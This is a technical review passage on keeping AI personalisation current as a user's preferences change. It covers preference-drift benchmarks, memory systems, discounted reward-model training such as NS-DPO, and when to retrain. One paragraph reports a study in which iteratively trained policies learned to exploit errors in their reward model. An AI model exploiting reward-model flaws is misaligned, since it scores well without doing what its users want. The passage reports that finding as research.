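Li and colleagues built their benchmark from cases like this one. A program first sets the preferences of 360 simulated users and when life events change those preferences. A language model then writes six months of conversation to match, about 4,300 turns per user. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference, although later conversations may express it. Each of the 4,245 questions offers five replies, and if the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference. The researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history, so scores can fall below the 20% expected from guessing.

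The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly, and ten models scored below 20%. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers fit the old preference, and every model exceeded the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly. All 25 models also did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from finding and applying a preference in a long history, whether or not it has changed.

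With shorter histories, wrong answers were more likely to match the outdated preference. When the user had last expressed the preference within two weeks of the question, accuracy on unchanged preferences rose slightly, but the gap widened to 5.7 points and 47.7% of wrong answers matched the outdated preference.

A designer also can't assume that a model will follow the majority of the records in its prompt. In most histories, the user expressed the new preference more often than the old one, but this didn't reliably improve accuracy. On one of the three sets of conversations, average accuracy was 20.8% when the new preference was more frequent and 34.4% when the old one was.

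Li and colleagues tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences. Given the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Their scores fell to 27.0% and 58.0% when they were given only the conversations that expressed the old preference, described the event or expressed the new preference, so irrelevant text wasn't the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points. The models could use a change when the prompt stated it, but they often failed to infer it.

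Some of these inferences are debatable, since a new chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion. Three annotators checked 60 questions, using the old preference and the conversation about the event. A majority chose the intended new preference on 86.7% of the questions, so a perfect score may not be a realistic target.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a million real likes, skips and other social media reactions from 200 users over 30 days, which GPT-5.5 expanded into posts, chats and calendars. One task asks for advice after a preference has changed or a temporary interest has ended. The table shows how GPT-5.5 scored with three kinds of memory. Mem0 is a commercial system that stores facts from conversations and retrieves them by similarity.

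| What GPT-5.5 received | Score on changed preferences | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 73.1% | 412,600 |
| A text summary, updated as the history grew | 79.7% | 4,600 |
| Facts retrieved by Mem0 | 56.9% | 2,800 |

The summary scored highest of the eight systems tested and Mem0 lowest. Claude Opus 4.8, which searched the files itself, scored 65.7%. But Mem0 scored higher than the summary, 57.7% to 46.2%, on a separate task that involved ranking posts before and after a short-term interest expired. A summary may keep the main direction of a change but lose the detail of when an interest ended.

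Each user in PersonaMem-v3 is artificial, drawn from the pooled reactions of about ten people with similar interests. The underlying dataset pools these reactions to protect privacy. An apparent change in a user's preferences could therefore be a switch from one person's taste to another's.

### Histories without noise

These benchmarks mainly test whether a model can follow a real change in preference. In HorizonBench, every remark reflects the user's preferences at the time, and these stay fixed between life events, so if two remarks conflict, the preference must have changed. But the earlier studies of repeated items found that real raters contradict themselves about a quarter to a third of the time when they answer the same question twice.

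A program that did well on HorizonBench could therefore do badly with an editor. Suppose the editor steadily picks the longer draft 80% of the time, and the program treats the latest similar answer as the current preference. It will predict correctly 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always predicted the longer draft.

PersonaMem-v3 includes noise to some extent. Jiang and colleagues ignored isolated contradictions and accepted a preference only after repeated evidence, with a higher threshold for lasting preferences than for short-term ones. But they chose these thresholds themselves, so the benchmark rewards a system for separating noise from change as they did.

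To make their simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event, such as a new experience, might affect, once before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This figure isn't corrected for noise in the ratings, and it excludes events that shifted only one preference.

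The same participants also rated 52 everyday preferences in every survey. The researchers have released those ratings, which could support a better test of drift detection because they cover both short and long intervals.

### Favouring recent or informative records

The simplest remedy is to multiply each record's similarity by a discount for age, as in the weighted vote. The closest test to this in HorizonBench used recency alone, giving the model only the ten latest turns. The table shows how this compared, on questions about changed preferences, with giving the model the full history or the ten turns that best matched the question.

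| Model | Full history | Ten best by shared words | Ten best by embedding | Ten latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.1% | 42.2% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 25.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.1% | 17.5% | 18.0% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.3% | 18.0% | 17.5% | 14.1% |

Every selection did worse than the full history. Searching by shared words found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size. Selecting the ten most recent turns was no better overall, but ten turns are less than half of an average conversation in this benchmark, and the latest conversation may be unrelated to the question. The result is weak evidence about the effect of mildly discounting older comparisons, or of searching by similarity within the editor's last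 80.

Qin and colleagues instead score a record by how much it changes the predicted answer. For a question q with correct answer a, the score of record c is

log p(a | q, c) − log p(a | q).

Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that the editor will choose the shorter draft, and reading one stored record raises this to 80%. If the editor chose the shorter draft, that record scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. A record on the same topic that leaves the prediction at 50% scores zero, and an outdated one that lowers it to 20% scores −0.92.

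The formula requires the correct answer, which the program has only for past questions. For new questions, Qin and colleagues use two steps. The program first keeps the 10 or 20 records that most increase the probability of the question itself. A language model, fine-tuned (trained further) on the scores from past questions, then picks up to five of these records. The first step probably can't filter out stale judgements, because an old remark about length increases the probability of a question about length as much as a recent remark does.

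On PersonaMem, an earlier benchmark in the same series as PersonaMem-v3, the method answered 75.7% of questions correctly with a 9-billion-parameter model. The best competing memory system reached 55.7%. But the ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time, suggest that the scoring formula contributed little to this gain:

- Without fine-tuning, the model scored 59.5%, even when the program selected records using the correct answers. Selecting them by embedding similarity gave 56.8%, a difference of two questions out of 74.
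- When the researchers fine-tuned the model on labels from plain embedding similarity, it scored the same 75.7%.

Fine-tuning therefore explains most of the improvement on the benchmark where preferences change. The formula did help on MemBench-High, which tests preferences that users only imply. The method scored 77.3% there, compared with 68.6% when the training labels were based on similarity.

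### Storing the change itself

Another approach is to store the change as a record of its own, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from two conflicting remarks. *TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a program that does this in four steps:

1. It assigns each message to the topic with the closest summary, or starts a new topic if none is close enough.
2. If a message fits an existing topic but mostly mentions new things, the program marks it as a possible change.
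3. Once enough of these messages have built up, a language model compares them with older facts. For each change it finds, it writes down the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date.
4. When a question arrives, the program retrieves similar facts and follows links from them to the records of changes, stopping when these are no longer relevant.

The table compares the program with its best competitor on PersonaMem. The last two columns cover only questions about the user's latest preference.

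| Model and history length | All questions: TRANSMEM | All questions: best competitor | Latest preference: TRANSMEM | Latest preference: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 56.8% | 53.1% | 58.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 32,000 tokens | 69.3% | 64.4% | 82.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, 128,000 tokens | 48.0% | 46.3% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 128,000 tokens | 64.7% | 61.6% | 69.2% | 70.5% |

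The program's overall gains range from 1.8 to 4.8 points, but it shows no clear gain on questions about the latest preference. The shorter histories include only 17 such questions, so a 12-point difference amounts to two answers. The longer histories include 689, and on those the program scores about the same as its best competitor.

The ablations suggest that the records of changes improve accuracy. With the smaller model, replacing them with facts from nearby dates lowered overall accuracy from 56.8% to 53.5% on short histories and from 48.0% to 46.5% on long ones. Keeping the records but retrieving them by similarity, without following links, gave 54.3% and 46.9%.

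The second step could fail when a rater reverses a preference. Suppose an editor who used to praise full summaries now praises short ones. The topic is still summaries, so the program could treat the new message as a repeat and never check whether the preference has changed.

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) adds a log to an ordinary memory system. Whenever the system revises a memory, the log keeps the old and new versions, the reason and the evidence. On 505 questions about changing preferences, this raised average accuracy across eight models from 47.3% to 49.0%, though one model lost 2.9 points. In a breakdown by question type, accuracy rose by 5.2 points where the answer depended on how a preference had developed over time, but fell by 0.9 points where two preferences conflicted and the model had to decide which mattered more.

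Some memory systems delete an old fact when a new one contradicts it. *TSUBASA* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) replaces deletion with an action called RECONCILE, which merges the two facts into one dated note. For the editor, the note might read, "Previously preferred longer drafts, but since session 11 prefers shorter ones." A language model chooses whether to reconcile the facts, add a new memory, update an existing one or ignore the new information.

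Zhang and Wang tested the system on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, and scored its answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. The system scored 44.7, compared with 30.6 for Mem0, but a version that added every new fact without updating or merging anything scored 45.2. Updating and merging raised the score on questions about time from 42.1 to 45.8 but lowered it on simple factual questions. This comparison covers all the actions together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RECONCILE. LoCoMo also tests memory for facts more than the ability to track changing preferences.

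The best support for recording preference changes is still the HorizonBench experiment, in which one sentence noting the change added 11 to 22 points, but that sentence was always true. An editor who steadily picks the longer draft 80% of the time will pick the shorter one about eight times in a session of 40, and a language model could mistake any of those choices for a change in preference and record it. The model might then follow this false record as readily as a true one.

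A personal system can reduce this risk by writing the sentence only after repeated pairs have confirmed the change. For the first editor, the program could then add, "Since session 11, the editor has usually preferred shorter drafts for the phone edition." It should keep the original comparisons in the archive so that it can remove the sentence if later answers contradict it. No benchmark described here tests this combination.

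### Inferring a reward function from the prompt

A language model that reads judgements can also work more like a reward model. In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use in-context learning to infer a person's reward function from a few comparisons. They train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on comparisons from many people. Given some of a new person's answers, the transformer predicts the next one without retraining.

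The version they analyse mathematically is close to a weighted vote. Let d be the difference between the two options' features, such as length and number of quotations, and let z be +1 if the person chose the first option and −1 if they chose the second. For a new pair with difference q, the predicted probability of choosing the first option is

σ((1/N) × Σ zᵢ dᵢᵀUq).

The sum covers the N examples in the prompt. The matrix U, which the model learns in training, determines how strongly each example counts for the new pair. The formula doesn't include the age of an answer, so old answers count as much as new ones.

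Sun and colleagues prove that this version can't predict everyone's choices correctly, even with unlimited examples. For example, if length is the only feature and a person picks the longer draft 80% of the time, the average z is 0.6 and the true score gap is 1.39, so the model must multiply the average by 2.3. For someone who picks the longer draft 95% of the time, the average is 0.9, and the same multiplier predicts only 89%. With several features, this distortion can also make the model favour the wrong option. The proof depends on the model's simple formula. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the same answers would recover the right gaps, given enough varied comparisons.

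Response times can supply the missing information about the strength of a preference. Sun and colleagues assume that evidence builds up in the person's mind until it reaches a threshold for one option, so people decide faster when they have a strong preference. In this model,

score gap = average z / (2 × average response time).

In the model's units of time, a decision takes 0.25 on average when the person is indifferent, 0.22 when they choose one option 80% of the time and 0.15 when they choose it 95% of the time. The formula then gives the correct gap in every case.

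In simulations, response times raised the simple model's accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1% for people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it from 93.6% to 87.8% for people like those in training. Another test used data from an experiment in which 42 participants chose between pairs of foods. With 16 example choices from people left out of training, GPT-2's accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them.

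An editor's response times would be harder to use. The theory averages the times of many people who share the same preferences, but a personal system has only one rater. It could average that rater's times over repeated pairs, but the editor may answer faster on a pair they have already seen. Reading also takes much longer than looking at two foods, so the time may depend more on the length of the drafts than on the strength of the preference. The program would have to record when the editor finished reading, or at least adjust for the number of words.

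Sun and colleagues tested new people, not one person whose preferences had changed. The method might still work after a confirmed change in the editor's preferences, because the program could treat the editor as a new person and prompt the model with only the comparisons made after the change. Sixteen comparisons would take less than half a session to collect, and the program could use them without first retraining a reward model.

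## Retraining a reward model: weights and timing

A reward model fitted before session 11 keeps scoring long drafts higher until someone refits it, whatever the editor has answered since. How much a refit helps depends on how heavily it weights the old comparisons and how soon it happens. A model refitted weekly with equal weight on every comparison still favours long drafts in session 20, and a model refitted yearly with well-chosen weights can take almost a year to reflect the editor's new preference.

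### Discounting the training loss

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply each comparison's penalty in the fit by a weight that shrinks with age:

loss = Σ −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)).

T is the current time step, t is the step in which the rater made the comparison, and s is the score the model is learning for the present. The latest comparisons come from step T − 1, so they get full weight. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary loss.

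After session 12, the editor's archive holds 400 comparisons from before the reversal and 80 from after it. The table shows what the one-parameter length model would learn from them under four weightings, calculated from the editor's rates of 80% and 20%.

| Weighting | Share of weight on the 80 new comparisons | Predicted chance of picking the longer draft | Score advantage of the longer draft | Effective sample size |
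|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 17% | 70% | 0.85 | 480 |
| γ = 0.95 per weekly session | 21% | 67% | 0.72 | 466 |
| γ = 0.961 per comparison | 96% | 22% | −1.24 | 50 |
| New comparisons only | 100% | 20% | −1.39 | 80 |

A discount factor of 0.961 per comparison looks almost the same as 0.95 per session, but it applies 40 times as often and amounts to 0.20 per session. Son and colleagues used 0.95 in several experiments, where a time step held about 100 comparisons. If a designer copied that number and treated each weekly session as a step, the model would still recommend long drafts.

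Strong discounting leaves an effective sample of only about 50 comparisons for fitting the whole model. That is enough to estimate the length preference alone, where the standard error of the score advantage is about 0.35, but too few to estimate the dislike of factual errors, which only a quarter of the comparisons involve. The editor's steady 95% rejection rate corresponds to a score gap of 2.94. With 12 or 13 effective comparisons, the standard error of that gap is roughly 1.3, compared with 0.42 if all 120 comparisons on errors counted fully.

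With so few comparisons, the editor may well have rejected the faulty draft every time. The loss then keeps falling as the score gap grows, and only old answers with almost no weight limit the gap. Son and colleagues prevent this in their theoretical analysis by adding a penalty on large parameters. A designer who does the same should rescale the penalty, because the discounted weights add up to about 25 instead of 480. A penalty tuned on the undiscounted archive therefore becomes about 19 times as strong relative to the data and pulls every score towards zero.

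### Tests of the discounted loss

Son and colleagues built the discount into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO starts from a reference copy of the language model and treats the following quantity as a draft's score:

s(draft) = τ × log(π(draft) / π_ref(draft)).

Here π is the probability that the model in training would write the draft, π_ref is the probability that the reference copy would, and τ is a constant. A draft scores highly if training has made the model more likely to write it. Putting this score into the discounted loss gives non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO.

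The theory behind NS-DPO shows how much harder learning becomes when preferences can change. For fixed preferences, standard upper bounds on the loss of reward shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving them takes four times the data. The NS-DPO bound shrinks with the fourth root, so halving it takes 16 times the data for the same total drift. The bound covers only a simple class of models, and setting γ by the paper's formula requires knowing an upper limit on the drift in advance.

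The experiment closest to a small personal model used eight parameters and 2,000 simulated comparisons, 20 in each of 100 time steps. The simulated preference stayed fixed for about a third of the steps, changed gradually over the next third, and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of the test comparisons correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97 per step. At 0.5 the effective sample size is about 60, so a small model can learn from that little data, at least when the simulated answers follow the model's own assumptions. Above 0.97 the results approached those of ordinary DPO. A sliding window was more sensitive to its length. It did best at about 33 steps, the length of the final stable period, and longer windows included contradictory comparisons.

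The other experiments trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Simulated change | Result on the latest preferences |
|---|---|
| Survey answers move gradually from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60% correct, undiscounted methods about 55% |
| Labels switch abruptly from one reward model to another | NS-DPO above 50% however many labels flipped, and up to about 20 points ahead of undiscounted methods |
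| Labels move gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | NS-DPO more than 10 points ahead of DPO |
| No change | NS-DPO and DPO about equal |

Adding the time step to the prompt, without discounting, made no meaningful difference to DPO on the survey data.

The researchers simulated drift by switching or blending reward models and national opinion groups, so none of these tests involved a rater who changed their mind. In one set of tests, they calculated γ from the time of the change, which a real system wouldn't have. Their formula gives a γ of 0.76 for a change at step 81 of 100 and 0.91 for a change at step 51.

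The test without drift is encouraging, but its discounting was mild. With 10,000 comparisons and γ at 0.95 per step, the effective sample size was still about 3,900. The test shows that a large language model can do without part of a big dataset, but it doesn't show that discounting an archive to 50 comparisons is harmless.

### Keeping what hasn't changed

The length preference and the dislike of errors need different rates of forgetting. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of language models that keep learning, describe a general form for this, which adds a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour to a loss on current preferences. They consider updating a model's preferences the least studied kind of continual learning. They say most existing methods prevent the loss of old behaviour, and few handle conflicts between old and new preferences.

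In a small reward model, the program can give each parameter its own penalty:

(λ/2) × (new value − old value)².

Suppose the program refits after session 12 on only the 80 new comparisons, of which 20 test errors and 60 test length. For the error parameter, it sets λ to 4.75 (100 × 0.95 × 0.05), which gives the old value about as much influence as the 100 earlier comparisons it was fitted to. The estimate then stays close to 2.94 and is nearly as precise as one from all 120 comparisons. For length, the program sets λ to 0.5, and the 60 new comparisons move the advantage of the longer draft from 1.39 to −1.25, close to its new value.

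This requires some evidence of what changed, which the repeated pairs can provide. It also requires parameters with clear meanings, and a large network has no single parameter for length. With such a network, the program can instead reweight the data, keeping old comparisons about errors at full weight and discounting only those about length. But if the longer draft in a comparison also contains the error, the comparison is about both length and errors, so discounting it also removes some evidence about errors.

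### Schedules, triggers and incremental updates

A program can refit the reward model on a fixed schedule, when its recent error rate crosses a threshold, or when a detector such as ADWIN finds a change in the errors. It can also update the model incrementally, making a small adjustment after every answer.

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared these options in 3,933 runs on simulated streams and two real datasets. One task was to classify network traffic as harmless or malicious, and the other was to classify loans by whether the borrower defaulted. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 full retrainings. A retrained model took effect only after a delay, during which the old one kept making predictions.

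With incremental updates, the choice of schedule or trigger hardly mattered. None of 54 paired comparisons showed a practically significant difference, which Dasari defined as more than 2 percentage points and large relative to the variation between pairs. On the simulated streams, models under all three retraining rules scored about 77% after the change, as did a model that was never fully retrained.

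Without incremental updates the differences were large. The table gives accuracy after the change on the simulated streams.

| Retraining rule | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule led by 8.6 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift. The triggers did better under recurring drift, but the error threshold's advantage there was not statistically significant. The schedule also had the highest average on both sets of real records, although each set provided only three versions of the stream.

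The error-threshold rule wasted its retrainings on noise. It retrained when the average error over 200 predictions passed 27%, and the normal error rate on the simulated streams was about 24%. Chance alone moves such an average by about 3 points, so it repeatedly passes 27% without any drift. With short delays, the rule used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. The editor's program would have the same problem. If the model is normally wrong 20% of the time, a 27% threshold applied to each weekly session would trigger a false alarm in 16% of weeks, about eight times a year.

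ADWIN, by contrast, triggered too few retrainings under gradual drift. It used only 30% of those allowed, because a slow rise in errors rarely produces a clear difference between an older and a newer period.

Delays caused further losses. In one setting, retraining was scheduled every 500 predictions, but each new model took 520 predictions to train and deploy. The program couldn't start a retraining while another was in progress, so it skipped every second one. But under abrupt drift, longer delays raised the error-threshold method's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%, because they prevented many premature retrainings and left some available for after the change.

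Dasari's model was a linear classifier that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, and none of the data recorded preferences. The limit on retrainings also accounts for much of the result. Dasari allowed at most 20 in a simulated stream of 10,000 examples, while the editor's program could refit a small model after every session, or 250 times in 10,000 comparisons. If refitting takes very little computation, a false alarm wastes only that computation and doesn't use up one of a limited number of retrainings.

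The finding about incremental updates is therefore more useful for one rater. For a linear reward model, the update after each answer is

new weight = old weight + η × (y − p) × d.

Here y is 1 if the rater picked the first draft and 0 otherwise, p is the model's predicted probability that the rater would pick the first draft, d is the difference between the drafts on the feature, and η sets the step size. Later updates gradually replace the influence of earlier ones, so η acts as a discount factor. For a preference near 50% and a d of 1, setting η to 0.16 discounts old comparisons at about the same rate as γ = 0.961. By calculation, a length model updated this way would switch to recommending shorter drafts about 20 comparisons after the editor's reversal, compared with 18 for a discounted refit.

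Incremental updates also preserve preferences that the current questions don't test. If two drafts are equally accurate, d is zero for accuracy, so the weight on accuracy stays the same however often the editor judges length. Local forgetting in a case base has a similar effect. Preferences are preserved this way in a linear model with separate features, but not in a neural network, where one parameter can affect many features.

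Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, tested linear-style and neural models on records of human movement, industrial processes and vehicles, and on simulated systems. After a sudden change, retraining on data collected since the change often did better than incremental updates, if the program waited for enough data. Retraining too early fits the model to noise, but the outdated model stays in use during the wait, so the program shouldn't wait too long.

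Their method determines when there is enough data without training the main model. It predicts each new observation from similar ones collected since the alarm, and triggers retraining once closer neighbours give consistently better predictions. It also requires an effective sample size of at least C × (d + 1), where d is the number of variables and C is a constant. The method assumes that each observation develops from the one before, as in a physical process, so it doesn't suit an editor's unrelated pairs of drafts. The sample-size rule is still a useful reason to wait longer before refitting a model with more features. After the editor's reversal, five new answers would point a length-only model in the right direction 94% of the time, but they couldn't determine eight weights.

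### When retraining pays for itself

Retraining costs computing time and someone's work to check the result, while keeping an outdated model costs poor choices. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both costs into one formula:

total cost = eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods).

Retraining is worthwhile if the reduction in error rate, summed over the periods in which the new model is in use, exceeds α = c/(eN), where c is the cost of retraining once, e is the cost of a wrong decision, and N is the number of decisions per period.

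The main difficulty is expressing c and e in the same unit. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023), which addresses an earlier version of the problem, gives the example of an operator who would accept 30 extra wrong predictions to save one second of training. Five seconds of training then counts the same as 150 wrong predictions.

Suppose the editor's program chooses 100 summaries a week by itself, and retraining is as undesirable as eight poor choices, so α is 0.08. After the reversal at session 11, 80% of the old model's choices are drafts the editor would reject, compared with 20% for a correctly updated model. Retraining therefore prevents 60 poor choices a week, enough to offset the eight in about a day. If the editor's preference for long drafts had only weakened from 80% to 60%, retraining would prevent no poor choices, since both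 models would still choose the longer draft.

When preferences drift gradually, the best retraining interval balances the work of retraining against the errors that build up between retrainings. In a simple example, the error rate rises by one percentage point each week after retraining.

| Weeks between retrainings | Retraining cost per week | Extra poor choices per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
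| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

If g is the weekly rise in the error rate, the best retraining interval is √(2α/g) weeks, or four weeks here. Retraining twice or half as often raises the combined burden of retraining and errors by only 25%. If retraining a large model is as much of a burden as 800 poor choices, the best interval is 40 weeks, so a designer has good reason to keep a personal reward model small.

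After four weeks, the extra poor choices add up to eight, which equals the cost of retraining. One of the rules Mahadevan and Mathioudakis proposed works this way, retraining when the accumulated cost of an outdated model passes a threshold. They count only errors on data similar to the questions the model will have to answer. In their example, a firm that predicts the prices of mansions gains little by retraining after studio apartments change in price. If the editor's taste has changed only for the weekend paper, the program can likewise wait to retrain until it next has to choose drafts for that edition.

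One rater provides too little data to measure a slow decline in the model's accuracy. The error rate from a session of 40 comparisons has a standard error of about 6 points, and pooling four sessions only reduces that to 3. The program couldn't reliably detect a one-point weekly rise in the error rate before retraining was due. This favours retraining on a fixed schedule for slow drift, with an extra refit when repeated pairs confirm an abrupt change. Dasari didn't test such combinations but suggests doing so.

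Regol and colleagues forecast the decline instead. Their method fits a simple regression to the accuracy of past models at different ages and uses it to compare cautious estimates of the future costs of keeping and replacing the current model. Over a range of retraining costs, it had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity price data, it retrained 2.5 times on average when the retraining cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high. One version of ADWIN, a drift detector, retrained once on average in both cases because it doesn't take cost into account. The forecasts needed a history of several earlier models, which a new personal system doesn't have.

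They also prove a limit that can rule out retraining altogether. If replacing a model with the next period's never changes the error rate by more than L, the best plan over T periods includes at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where α is the cost of retraining. For eight weeks, an L of one point and an α of 80 poor choices, the limit is below zero, so the program should keep its model.

Unlike Dasari's experiment, the simulations in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) favour retraining in response to drift over retraining on a calendar. A second "shadow" model learns from every new observation and replaces the deployed model when the two have moved too far apart. The combined cost of retraining and lost accuracy averaged 32% less than under a tuned calendar, and was lower in all 72 settings with drift. When nothing changed, this rule retrained 1.4 times in 200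 periods, while the calendar retrained 47 times. Katz set no fixed limit on retrainings, so early false alarms couldn't prevent later retraining, which may explain part of the disagreement with Dasari. The simulations also used a simple model for which the distance between the two versions has an exact formula.

For the editor, the shadow model would be the weekly refit. Since the program has already trained it, Katz's rule would save only the work of checking and deploying it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a more mixed result from an experiment with rules fixed in advance. A triggered method cost more than periodic retraining under two kinds of drift and less under a third. On streams without drift, the triggered method never retrained, while the periodic method retrained three times.

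### Starting afresh or continuing from the old model

For a linear reward model with a penalty on its weights, the loss has a single lowest point. A refit that runs to completion reaches it from any starting values, so starting from the old weights saves time but doesn't change the result.

The parameters a neural network starts from can affect both how long it takes to train and how accurate it becomes. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) trained an image-recognition network on 70 categories of pictures and then added 30 more. Continuing from the old parameters, using all the old and new pictures, took about as long as starting from random values and gave lower accuracy. Shrinking the old parameters to 40% of their size and adding a little random noise before continuing made training faster and the network more accurate. Combined with changes to the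 regularization penalty, the choice of examples and the learning rate, this matched the accuracy of a fresh start with 2.7 times less computation.

In that experiment the old labels stayed correct. After the editor's reversal, many old labels are wrong, and the old network is a good starting point for scoring accuracy but a bad one for scoring length. If the program stops training after a few steps, the parameters stay near their old values, much as they would with a penalty for changing them. The retraining may then appear to fail even though the new comparisons are clear. Before using the retrained network, the program should test it on recent comparisons left out of training.

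The choice of old data matters as much as the starting point. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites an earlier image study in which a network was trained in ten stages. The final network was about as accurate as one trained from scratch when each stage included all the earlier images, but about 17 points worse when the stages included none of them. For the editor, leaving out the archive could weaken the preference for accurate drafts, while including all of it at full weight would bring back the preference for long ones. Discounting only the old comparisons about length avoids both problems.

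Anyone who retrains a reward model should also keep the old one. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats returning to an earlier version and alerting a person as alternatives to retraining. An editor who wants short bulletins only during an election could return to the earlier model the day after the vote. But a rollback would also undo any other changes learned since then, such as a stricter standard for quotations.

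### When another model learns from the reward model

So far, the editor's program has only chosen between finished drafts, so a refitted reward model takes effect at once. Many systems also train a language model, called the policy, to write drafts that the reward model scores highly. After the reward model changes, the policy still produces drafts suited to the old one. If it has learned to write only long drafts, the updated reward model can at best select the shortest of them.

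The policy therefore needs its own training run, which lengthens the delay. Chen and colleagues note that standard training from human feedback can't take in later preferences unless the whole process is repeated. At 60 poor summaries a week, the editor's readers see about 86 more if that takes ten days. With a run that long, a program that schedules an update every week and can't run two at once will also skip every second one, as in Dasari's experiment.

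Continuing from the current policy to save time can produce a worse policy than restarting from the original version. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with small language models. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest outputs, trained a new reward model from the same base, and trained the policy on it. Policies that restarted from their original version each round did best. Those that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

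In the same experiments, reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds led to better policies than those trained on the latest round alone. A larger reward model with fixed preferences supplied every label, so the old comparisons remained correct. The result shows that discarding accurate comparisons makes policies worse, but it can't show how quickly a policy would follow a rater whose preferences had changed.

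NS-DPO trains the policy directly on the discounted comparisons, so it needs one training run instead of two. That run still updates a language model, while a separate reward model for one rater can be small enough to refit after every session. Until the policy is retrained, the program can generate several drafts of different lengths with the current policy and use the refitted reward model to select one.

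## Comparing the two designs

A reweighted case base and a refitted reward model can both follow the editor's reversal, but researchers have rarely tested the two designs on the same changing data, and hardly ever on one person's comparisons. The closest controlled test, Shaker and Hüllermeier's *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams* from the mid-2010s, compared IBLStreams, which stores cases and predicts by a vote among the nearest ones, with five programs that fit models.

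### How well each design recovers

Real data rarely reveal when a change happened, or how well a program could have done afterwards. Recovery analysis gets around both problems by building a change into real data:

1. The researchers take two data sets with the same kinds of inputs and answers, and shuffle each one to remove any drift. These are streams A and B.
2. They build a third stream by drawing each example from A with probability λ(t) and otherwise from B, where λ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(4(t − t₀)/w)). The change is half complete at time t₀, and a larger w makes it slower.
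3. They run the same program on all three streams. It predicts each answer before learning from it.

The program's accuracy on A is its level before the change. Its accuracy on B is the highest it can be expected to reach afterwards, because on B it learned the new rule from the start. For several data sets, the researchers made B by reversing the answers in A, much as the first editor's preference reversed.

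The *duration* of a recovery is the share of the stream between the point where accuracy falls below 95% of its level on A and the point where it returns to 95% of its level on B. The *maximum performance loss* is the largest drop below the lower of those two levels, as a fraction of that level.

For the first editor, a well-trained program is right 80% of the time before the reversal and 20% of the time from then until it switches. The loss at the reversal is therefore (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 75%, however fast the program adapts. The average loss over a session of 40 comparisons starting at the reversal does depend on how fast it adapts. With a discount factor of 49/51, the program switches after 18 comparisons and averages 53% accuracy, a loss of 34%. With a window of 50, it switches after 26 and averages 41%, a loss of 49%.

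The table gives the results for tasks where the program had to choose a category.

| Data | Examples | IBLStreams | Fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer cases | 683 | Recovered after a deep drop | Neither of the two tested recovered |
| Blocks on a printed page | 5,473 | Recovered | The one tested did not recover |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | Recovered quickly | A decision tree recovered after a drastic drop |
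| Printed letters | 20,000 | Recovered | The one tested did not recover |
| Simulated, two categories | 125,000 | Recovered | Both recovered |
| Simulated, five categories | 125,000 | Recovered | The one tested recovered, a little more slowly |

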